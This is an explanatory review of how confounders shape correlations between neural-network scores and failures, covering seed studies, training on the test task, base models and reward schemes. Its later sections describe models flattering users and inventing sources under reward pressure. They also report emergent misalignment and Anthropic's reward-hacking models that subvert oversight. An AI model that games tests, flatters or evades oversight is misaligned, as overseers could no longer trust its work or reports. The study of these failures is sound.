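The contest had two tasks. The first included 96 networks that classify small photographs, in six groups with four to nine layers. The second included 54 networks that read house numbers, in four groups with seven, ten, ten and thirteen layers. Networks in the same group have the same number of layers but differ in batch size (the number of images processed before each update) and in regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training images. Forms of regularization include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and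 weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Within groups, more accurate networks generally had a larger norm, contrary to classical theory, and a smaller alpha. When Martin and Mahoney pooled all the groups, both trends held in the first task but reversed in the second, where the more accurate of the 54 networks tended to have a smaller norm and a larger alpha. This reversal can only happen if the more accurate groups had smaller norms and larger alphas on average.

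| Second task, group | Norm and accuracy: R² | Kendall's τ | Alpha and accuracy: R² | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, group A | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.64 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, group B | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −0.74 |

R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line accounts for. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of networks that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The published settings for group A allow only six networks, so its τ of −0.87 means that 14 of the 15 pairs were in opposite orders. Martin and Mahoney plotted the pooled trends but gave no coefficients for them.

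They named the seven-layer group as a possible exception, which they attributed to overtraining, where further gains on the training images make a network worse on new ones. But elsewhere they described group A and, to a lesser extent, the thirteen-layer group as overtrained. The clearest exception in the group statistics is the thirteen-layer group, where the norm had no relation to accuracy.

In the first task, τ ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 for the norm and from −0.55 to −0.10 for alpha. Those groups differed in more than depth. For example, the two groups with five layers differed in weight decay.

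### How the combined measure removes the reversal

Martin and Mahoney's preferred measure multiplies the two together in each layer and averages the result over the L layers:

α̂ = (1/L) Σ α_l log λ_l

Here α_l is the alpha of layer l and λ_l is the layer's largest eigenvalue. In the second task, more accurate networks had a lower α̂ both within every group and in the pooled data. Four invented networks, with identical layers for simplicity, show how the product can give this result.

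| Invented network | Accuracy | log λ | Alpha | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, weak regularization setting | 80% | 1.00 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Shallow, good setting | 82% | 1.05 | 3.5 | 3.68 |
| Deep, weak setting | 90% | 0.60 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| Deep, good setting | 92% | 0.63 | 4.4 | 2.77 |

At each depth, the better network has a larger norm and a smaller alpha, but the deep networks have smaller norms and larger alphas than the shallow ones. The product falls steadily because alpha falls by a larger factor than the norm rises within each depth, and the norm falls by a larger factor than alpha rises from shallow to deep. Real networks need not have these proportions.

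The combined measure removed a reversal in the second task, but it did much worse in the first, which had no reversal. Its τ there was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups, which is close to no relation. In the sixth group it was 0.70, so more accurate networks tended to have higher values, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Martin and Mahoney also had a stake in the result. They had developed the theory behind alpha and, with another colleague, had proposed the combined measure in earlier work. They first used alpha alone as a measure of quality after a preliminary look at these same networks. Instead of using the contest's scoring method, which aimed to detect causal relations, they looked for reversals between groups. Their plots and group statistics are still good evidence that the reversal exists, but a fair test of the measures would need networks that were not used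 to choose them.

### Choosing a depth and choosing a regularization setting

The pooled trend is useful for comparing two networks of different depths from the second task without test images, since the one with the smaller norm is probably more accurate. Someone choosing the dropout or weight decay for a ten-layer network should instead use the trend within the ten-layer groups, where the more accurate networks tend to have larger norms and smaller alphas. An engineer who relied on the pooled trend and increased the weight decay to shrink the norm would probably make the network less accurate.

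The evidence for choosing a depth is weaker than the number of networks suggests, because the 54 networks cover only three depths. With only three depth groups, an unmeasured difference between them could easily produce a trend.

The trends within groups may not be causal either. Dropout might raise a network's accuracy and lower its alpha through separate mechanisms, in which case lowering alpha by other means would not improve accuracy. Martin and Mahoney accepted that the pooled trend and the group trends can both be correct, and that simple statistics cannot determine which, if either, reflects a cause.

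A researcher who studies failure rates also has to choose between the overall trend and the trend within groups, where models are grouped by laboratory or base model instead of by depth. A developer who wants to adjust one model needs the trend among closely related models.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

The most similar models differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, which usually include the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Since these models have the same developer, training recipe and size, none of those factors can explain a correlation between two failures across these models. If the correlation is not a coincidence, the random choices must have led some runs to learn something that affects both failures.

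The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and 2020 and used BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

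McCoy and colleagues then gave the models questions on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the sentences share the same words will wrongly answer that it does. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions that swap subject and object like this, and from 5% to 55% across all questions targeting the word-overlap shortcut. The models' nearly identical scores on the ordinary test gave no indication of these differences.

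McCoy and colleagues did not report correlations between types of question, but their published standard deviations allow a rough estimate. The word-overlap category has five subcategories, and the model's score for the category is their average. Across the 100 models, the standard deviations of the five scores were 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 percentage points. If the five had varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would have been

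√(17² + 18² + 14² + 15² + 1²) / 5 ≈ 6.4 points.

If scores on the five kinds of sentence had been perfectly correlated across models, the standard deviation of the models' average scores would have been (17 + 18 + 14 + 15 + 1)/5 = 13 points. It was actually 12, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 (or anywhere from about 0.65 to 1, because the published figures are rounded). Models that avoided the shortcut in one kind of sentence therefore mostly avoided it in the others too.

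### Failures on different stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined whether different kinds of failure are also correlated across seeds. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds, then trained each copy 20 times on the same sentence task, which gave 100 models. They tested these models on HANS, the test from McCoy and colleagues, and on 11 other stress tests, some of which add spelling errors or meaningless phrases to the sentences. Most of these tests had two versions, each using a different genre of text.

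| Pair of tests | Rank correlation across 100 models |
|---|---|
| Antonyms in two genres | 0.8 |
| Spelling errors in two genres | 0.8 |
| Mismatched sentence length in two genres | 0.3 |
| Negation and word overlap | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Negation and spelling errors | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Antonyms and mismatched length | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| HANS and any other test | −0.1 to 0.2 |

The correlations are mostly high between two versions of the same test and low between different tests. Together with the estimate from the 2019 data, this suggests that seeds changed how much a model relied on particular shortcuts, not its general tendency to take shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that the models varied along many dimensions.

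Some of the correlations in the middle of the table are also less certain than 100 models would suggest, because the models came from only five pretraining runs. The formula for the effective number of models applies here, with each pretraining run as a family of 20. D'Amour and colleagues published F statistics, which compare the differences between pretraining runs with those within them. An F statistic implies a correlation of (F − 1)/(F + 19) between siblings, which is 0.48 for negation and 0.55 for spelling errors. For this pair of tests, the 100 models are worth

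100 / (1 + 19 × 0.48 × 0.55) ≈ 17

independent ones. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 then runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 for 100 independent models.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained models to rate the similarity of two sentences, and measured how closely the ratings followed gender stereotypes about jobs. Across 100 models, the correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model's reliance on gender was only weakly related to its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21), so doing the task well did not require the stereotype.

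Image classifiers gave similar results. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed and tested them on distorted pictures. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. No correlation between accuracy on two kinds of distortion was distinguishable from zero, and the same was true of 30 larger networks. But with 50 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be distinguishable from zero, so the experiment may have missed weak correlations.

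### Seed studies of newer language models

BERT sentence classifiers are far simpler than today's chatbots, but more recent studies have repeated the comparison with models that write text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models. Together with the five original runs, this gives ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. On multiple-choice questions, two runs of the same size typically achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

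Two of the ten runs at the largest size went wrong. Their training loss, which should fall fairly smoothly, had sudden spikes, and their final accuracy was unusually low. Such runs can produce a strong correlation on their own. Suppose that two failure rates are unrelated among the eight normal runs, but both are five standard deviations higher in the two bad runs. The correlation over all ten is then 0.8. Differences in recipe or size can't explain this correlation, because all ten runs share both. It shows only that training sometimes breaks down and damages many abilities at once. Researchers should check whether a correlation across seeds remains after they exclude the worst runs.

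Training that runs smoothly can also produce very different models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, models trained from different random seeds split into two clusters, one that does well and one that does badly. A model's size changes its odds of being in the better cluster, so a researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden jump in performance that is partly luck.

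Failures that concern safety researchers also vary with the seed. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model after further training ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. The further training made the model more harmful in every case, but by different amounts. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models for human-like errors of judgment after training with three seeds. On some of these tests, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the pretraining data accounted for about half of the differences in how often the models complied with harmful requests, but that the individual pretraining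 run mostly determined which requests they complied with.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the results may not carry over. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while the smallest never did. If this trend continues at larger sizes, copies of a frontier model trained with different seeds may differ too little to measure a correlation between their failures. Training many copies of a large model is also expensive. Another team trained ten copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, but van der Wal and colleagues noted that they are not publicly available.

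### Weak correlations and noisy tests

A weak correlation across seeds may only mean that the models hardly differ, since a narrow range weakens correlations, as it does among models of similar capability. The accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers on ordinary pictures varied only about as much as it would if errors were distributed among the networks at random, so it could not have correlated strongly with anything.

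*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured the problem by training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across seeds, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of test questions was 0.21 points. Real differences between the trained copies therefore accounted for (0.21/0.80)², or about 7%, of the variance. For the larger BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so real differences accounted for 86%.

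This share is the reliability of the test. Noise reduces a correlation according to

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two failures were perfectly correlated and each test had a reliability of 7%, the observed correlation would be 0.07. With a reliability of 86%, it would be 0.86. The formula also helps to interpret the BERT stress tests, where the two versions of the mismatched-length test correlated with each other at only 0.3, and those of the antonym test at 0.8. If we take these figures as the tests' reliabilities, a perfect correlation between the two failures would produce an observed correlation of only √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.49.

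In principle, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation. Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904, and *Measured or Real?* (2026) examines cases in which it fails. If both reliabilities are 7%, the correction turns an observed correlation of 0.1 into 1.4, which is impossible. A better remedy is to test each model on many more questions, which raises the reliability, but this cannot help if models trained with different seeds really do behave alike.

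As with the general alignment factor, a mechanism that is equally strong in every model does not show up in a correlation across models. On passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models got more than 4% of the questions right. The word-overlap shortcut probably explains both this failure and the failures on swapped subjects and objects. But since every model failed on passives almost every time, the correlation could hardly show the connection.

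### From a strong correlation to a mechanism

A strong correlation across training runs with different seeds is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the same correlation across models from different companies, but it does not identify the mechanism. A run that learns to compare word order may fail less on two tests because both depend on word order. It may also have learned something else that matters for only one of the tests.

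Some researchers have therefore looked inside the models that differ. Later work on McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that models that avoided the word-overlap shortcut and models that relied on it occupy separate basins of the loss landscape. The loss landscape maps every possible setting of a model's weights to the model's error on its task. Two models are in the same basin if one's weights can be gradually changed into the other's without passing through much worse models. The two groups had therefore learned different solutions to the task, rather than one solution to different degrees.

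*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the ten-seed Pythia models made sudden gains on a task when they learned the attention patterns that matter for that task. An attention pattern determines which earlier words a model draws on when it processes a given word. The timing of the gains varied at random between seeds. If two tasks depended on the same pattern, the seeds that had learned it would do better on both, so scores on the two tasks would be correlated across seeds. Researchers could check whether the pattern causes the correlation by disabling it in a model that has learned it.

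## Training recipes and base models as hidden common causes

Most studies compare models with different training recipes rather than copies that differ only in their random seed, and developers rarely publish a recipe in full. If one ingredient raises two scores in every model that receives it, the scores will correlate across models, and researchers who don't know which models received it can't adjust for it in the usual way. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a way to adjust for one such ingredient without knowing which models received it.

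Training on the test task means using knowledge about a test's tasks during training. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is cheating. Alibaba, for instance, added instruction data to the pretraining text for its Qwen models. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

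### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the knowledge test MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. By this estimate, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens used about as much compute as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. They then fitted the regression

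A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. The threshold c_e is the value of log C below which models score at chance, and r is that chance accuracy. Above the threshold, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. The remainder ε is noise.

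The estimate of θ was 0.073 for MMLU and 0.191 for GSM8K, so newer models were about 7 and 19 percentage points ahead. Both gaps were statistically significant with standard errors clustered by model family. The clustering matters because only 20 of the 56 models date from 2024, and eight of those are Qwen models.

Such a gap makes two scores correlate even if nothing else connects them. Suppose that half the models are newer, and that among models of the same age and compute the two scores vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K (both figures are invented). The difference between newer and older models then accounts for 45% of the variance in MMLU scores and 39% in GSM8K scores, so the correlation across all the models is √(0.45 × 0.39), or about 0.42.

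To test whether training on the test task explained the gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was −0.005 for MMLU and equally small for GSM8K, and neither value was statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training.

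### Recreating the gap and removing it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran two further checks using only the older models. They first fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals on the same data, and the difference shrank to about 0.6 points on each test. These results show that this kind of training is enough to produce a gap of the observed size, and that equal fine-tuning can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

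In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the tests instead of the models. MMLU lists four possible answers to each question, and the model picks one. The usual versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, do not list the answers. The researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. This is called a cloze test. They rewrote ARC and HellaSwag as multiple-choice tests and ran MMLU as a cloze test.

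| Benchmark | Gap in cloze form | Gap in multiple-choice form | Multiple-choice gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, whichever group was ahead. Only the gaps in the third column are statistically significant. The questions are the same in both forms, so memorised test questions and greater knowledge are both unlikely explanations. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

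Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found gaps when they grouped the models by language instead of age. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English. After equal fine-tuning, these gaps were also small and statistically insignificant, so the year 2023 has no special role. A model's age and its languages are both rough indicators of how its developer trained it, and a researcher who knew only one of them could easily have mistaken it for the cause.

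### What a non-significant gap leaves open

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that the newer models' remaining advantage after equal fine-tuning was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% intervals therefore run from about −2.2 to 1.4 points on MMLU and from about −6.3 to 6.3 points on GSM8K. The newer models could still be 6 points ahead on GSM8K, a third of the original gap.

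To show that two groups are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, the MMLU result meets this test and the GSM8K result does not.

The adjustment also narrows the gap on newer benchmarks. In a longer version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. Newer models were ahead on all five before the adjustment. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished on GPQA and MuSR. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell by 40% to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. On MMLU Pro and the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, the gaps fell by 19% and 33% and remained significant.

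The adjustment may have worked less well on MMLU Pro because its questions have ten possible answers, while most of the training questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong answers from each question, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, although two thirds of the gap remained.

They concluded that newer models do better mainly because they were trained more on the test task. This causal reading assumes that the benefit of such training levels off, and that the fine-tuning was long enough for every model to reach that level. Otherwise models with a head start would stay ahead. It also assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. Their calculations also assume that training on the task adds to accuracy linearly, independently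 of the model's other qualities.

The fine-tuning may also have taught the older models something that the newer ones had learned in another way. For example, newer models might have been better at mathematics because their developers had used better textbooks. Working through 600,000 problems could still help older models catch up, and the gap would close for a reason unrelated to the test. This is unlikely for MMLU, because the newer models had no clear advantage on the same questions in cloze form. GSM8K had no such comparison, so the conclusion is less secure there.

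### The base model as a common cause

Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) instead used models that others had already fine-tuned. The Open LLM Leaderboard on Hugging Face listed the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues could identify the base model of 3,360 of them. They analysed more than 1,500 of these models to find out which abilities influence which others.

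Models fine-tuned from a stronger base model tend to score higher on all six benchmarks, so the base model is a common cause of the scores. Comparing only models with the same base model removes this influence. The relations between scores also differ from one base model to another. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B and tried to predict them, once using the whole leaderboard and once using only models with that base model. They repeated this for 20 different sets of hidden benchmarks, and the smaller sample gave the lower average error in 19 of them.

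### How differences between base models reveal an order

Jin and colleagues assumed that a few hidden abilities produce the benchmark scores and that some abilities influence others. For a model fine-tuned from base model k,

x = G z and z = A_k z + s_k

Here x is the list of benchmark scores and z is the list of hidden abilities. G maps abilities to scores and is the same for every base model. A_k gives how strongly each ability influences the others, which may differ between base models. The sources s_k are the parts of each ability that do not come from the other abilities, and the method assumes they are independent of one another.

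An invented example shows how this can reveal an order. Suppose there are two abilities, reasoning (R) and mathematics (M), and a benchmark measures each one perfectly. Among models fine-tuned from base model P, M = R + u, and among those fine-tuned from base model Q, M = 2R + u. The source u is the part of mathematical ability unrelated to reasoning.

The first step is independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent weighted sums of the scores. It finds R and M − R for P, and R and M − 2R for Q. The analysis does not determine which sum comes first. But R appears for both base models while the other sum changes, so R must be the ability that does not depend on the other. If mathematics had come first, the sum common to both base models would have been M.

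The analysis requires P and Q to differ. If M = R + u held for both, the analysis would find R and M − R each time, and either could come first. The scores also must not be normally distributed, because normally distributed scores can be written as sums of independent components in infinitely many ways.

With more abilities, the method finds the sum that all base models share, removes that part from the remaining sums, and looks for a second common direction, then a third. Because real data never fit exactly, it tries every possible order and keeps the one whose sources are closest to independent.

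Jin and colleagues chose three abilities, which they named general capability, instruction following and mathematical reasoning. The best fit came from four base models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. At most 4% of the average source came from the other sources, compared with 0% in a perfect fit. A one-point rise in instruction following raised mathematical reasoning by about 0.3 points for the two Llama models and by 0.5 to 0.6 points for the two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues suggested that mathematical problems require a model to follow instructions about the form of the answer.

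### Testing the order against its assumptions

Jin and colleagues named the abilities after finding them, by checking which benchmark each one resembled. The method leaves open how much of the earlier abilities is mixed into each one, so they chose the mixture that brought each ability as close as possible to a single benchmark. Even so, the second ability, called instruction following, gives a weight of 0.93 to IFEval, the benchmark for instruction following, and 0.77 to MATH. The third ability is almost identical to MATH, so an arrow from the second to the third may partly reflect the mathematics they share.

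They also fine-tuned the base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured the effect on MATH scores.

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after | Estimated strength of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% | 0.54 |

Multiplying each gain on IFEval by the strength of the arrow gives a predicted gain of roughly 10 points on MATH for all three models. The actual gains were 0, 5 and 3 points. Jin and colleagues regarded the experiment as support for the arrow, but it is weak support for the Qwen models and none for Llama-3-8B. One possible reason is that the training was too specific to IFEval, so the models may have become much better at that test but only slightly better at following instructions in general. Equal fine-tuning addresses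 a similar problem.

The assumption that the relations are linear is also doubtful. Better instruction following may raise a model's mathematics score until the model reliably gives its answers in the required format, and hardly raise it after that. The three abilities accounted for the scores on four benchmarks almost perfectly, but for the MuSR scores much less well.

Six is also a small number of benchmarks, and the order depends on which ones are included. With the six benchmarks of an older leaderboard, the first ability resembled truthfulness, followed by general reasoning and mathematics. With only MMLU's three mathematics subjects, college mathematics came before elementary and high-school mathematics, which Jin and colleagues called counterintuitive. It would be odd if models learned elementary mathematics as a result of college mathematics, so the method can produce an order that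 has little to do with how abilities develop.

The results also depend on the choice of base models. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller ones, the first ability changed from general reasoning to something like a trade-off between general and specialised skills. The arrow from instruction following to mathematics remained, which is some evidence for it.

People who fine-tune models choose their base models. Jin and colleagues warned about this for a different calculation, the average effect of fine-tuning on each benchmark. If teams that want a good mathematics model prefer Qwen because it gains more from mathematical training, models fine-tuned from Qwen will have received more of that training. The stronger arrow for Qwen could then reflect the teams' choices rather than a property of the base model.

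Models with the same base model can still differ in how they were fine-tuned. A skilled team may add both good instruction data and good mathematical data, while a careless team adds neither. Instruction-following and mathematics scores would then rise together across these models without either ability influencing the other. This would violate the assumption of independent sources. The leaderboard data cannot rule this out because they include the scores of finished models but very little about their training data.

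### Two rewards that raise two failures

A laboratory's reward scheme can link two failures, just as a team's choice of data can link two abilities. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A laboratory trains its models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. It rewards answers that please human raters, and raters like to hear that they are right, so the models learn to flatter. It also penalises the answer "I don't know", because customers complain about it, so a model that can't find a source for a user becomes more likely to invent one. The training makes both failures more frequent, although neither causes the other.

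Suppose ten laboratories each release one model. Four use both the reward for pleasing raters and the penalty, four use neither, one uses only the reward, and one uses only the penalty. The reward raises flattery from 10% to 30% of episodes, and the penalty raises invented sources from 5% to 25%. Across the ten models, the rates of flattery and invented sources correlate at 0.6, because laboratories that use one usually use the other.

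It would help to train four copies of one base model, one for each combination of the two policies. Adjusting for capability would not help, since nothing in the example depends on capability. Comparing models from the same laboratory would not help either if the laboratory trains them all the same way.

| Rewards pleasing answers | Penalises "I don't know" | Flattery | Invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
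| No | No | 10% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 25% |

In the first two rows, where the penalty is absent, the reward triples flattery and leaves invention unchanged. The last two rows show the same effect with the penalty present. Across the four copies, the correlation between flattery and invention is zero because the experimenter separately varied two policies that laboratories usually combine.

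If flattery led to invention, the second copy would also invent more sources than the first. If a single process caused both failures, either policy might raise both. A third possibility is that raters like answers with references and fail to check them, in which case the reward for pleasing answers would encourage invention directly. A rise in invention in the second copy could result from any of the three. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to reduce flattery in some other way, such as removing the user's opinion from the prompts, and see whether invention also falls.

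More test episodes let the experiment exclude smaller effects. If each copy has 1,000 episodes and the first two both invent sources in 5% of them, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 2 percentage points. A large effect of flattery on inventing sources would then be very unlikely, at least for these two training runs. Several runs with different random seeds would be needed to show that the result does not depend on the particular run.

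### Separating the rewards in practice

Laboratories often do not have two separate rewards to vary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. This prediction is then used as a single reward for all qualities of an answer. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), a conceptual paper, such a reward may mix raters' dissatisfaction with wrong answers and with socially uncomfortable ones. If so, an experimenter would have to change the comparisons. For example, they could leave out those in which the preferred answer agrees with the rater's opinion, while keeping the proportion that involve "I don't know" the same.

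How researchers measure flattery can also create a link. A common test states a wrong opinion and counts how often the model abandons its correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate combines how strongly the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Training after the base-model stage changes the model's firmness much more than the user's influence. A penalty on "I don't know" might make a model hold its answers more firmly. Its measured flattery would then fall even if users' opinions influenced it as much as before, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the penalty reduces flattery.

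*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both together are responsible. The paper also proposes a change to training that stops a model from agreeing with users more than it did before, while keeping its behaviour as close as possible to that of the ordinarily trained model.

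This would provide half of the experiment in the illustration. A researcher could train one copy with the constraint and one without, then compare how often each invents sources. The other half would vary the penalty on "I don't know" and measure flattery.

Researchers outside the laboratories usually cannot change the original rewards, but they could fine-tune open models on the same examples of admitting ignorance and then measure invented sources and flattery again. If the models then invented sources at similar rates but still differed as much as before in flattery, different training about ignorance would be a likely cause of the original differences in invention. The test would fail if the fine-tuning nearly eliminated invented sources in every model, because the correlation would then disappear whatever had caused it.

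## Reward hacking and broader misalignment within one model

The best-known finding from experiments on differently trained copies of one model is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow fault to unrelated situations. It would be the atomistic fallacy to conclude from one model that the same link holds across all models. Teams that tried other training methods have also found quite different results.

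### Insecure code and two control datasets

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tests several remedies, summarises the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with code containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and the answers did not warn of. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled the programming tasks from its training. The strength of the effect varied between models from the start, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

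Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets.

| Training data | What the user asks for | Code in the answer | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Flawed | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same task | Sound | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Flawed | No |

The secure dataset rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. The educational dataset is more informative. It contains exactly the same flawed code as the insecure one, so learning to write that code is not enough to make a model misbehave elsewhere. Betley's team suggested that the request makes the difference. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asks for it requires no bad intentions, but secretly adding flaws to a stranger's program is hard to explain without them.

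Dubiński and colleagues later found that this control worked better in some models than in others. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset seven times, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they framed the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, reached only 0.3% with the same training and framing.

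The pattern in GPT-4.1 is called conditional misalignment because it appears only when a prompt contains some cue from the training data. This makes failure rates hard to compare, since two researchers who chose different prompts could rank the same model among the least misaligned or the most. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25% when it was instructed to write each answer as a piece of Python text.

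### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

Betley's team had deliberately built a fault into their dataset. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on whether a company could cause the same effect by accident. They trained a model by reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own production training, with loopholes that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. To make sure the model found the loopholes, they told it about them. In some runs they did this in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), and in others they added synthetic documents (artificial articles about the hacks) to the model's earlier training.

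The model learned to reward hack, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models trained like this reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. The timing alone is weak evidence that the two are linked, since many things about a model change during training.

Inoculation prompting gives much better evidence. The developer adds a statement to the training prompt saying the hack is permitted, for example that passing the tests is the only goal and that hacking counts as good behaviour here. The statement is then left out when the model is tested. Dubiński and colleagues report that in Anthropic's experiment the inoculated model still hacked, but its broader misalignment was 75 to 90% lower. If misalignment is proportional to hacking, each percentage point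 of hacking brought only 10 to 25% as much misalignment as it did without inoculation. Adding a few words to the training prompt therefore greatly weakened the link between hacking and misalignment, which is the main evidence that the link depends on the training recipe.

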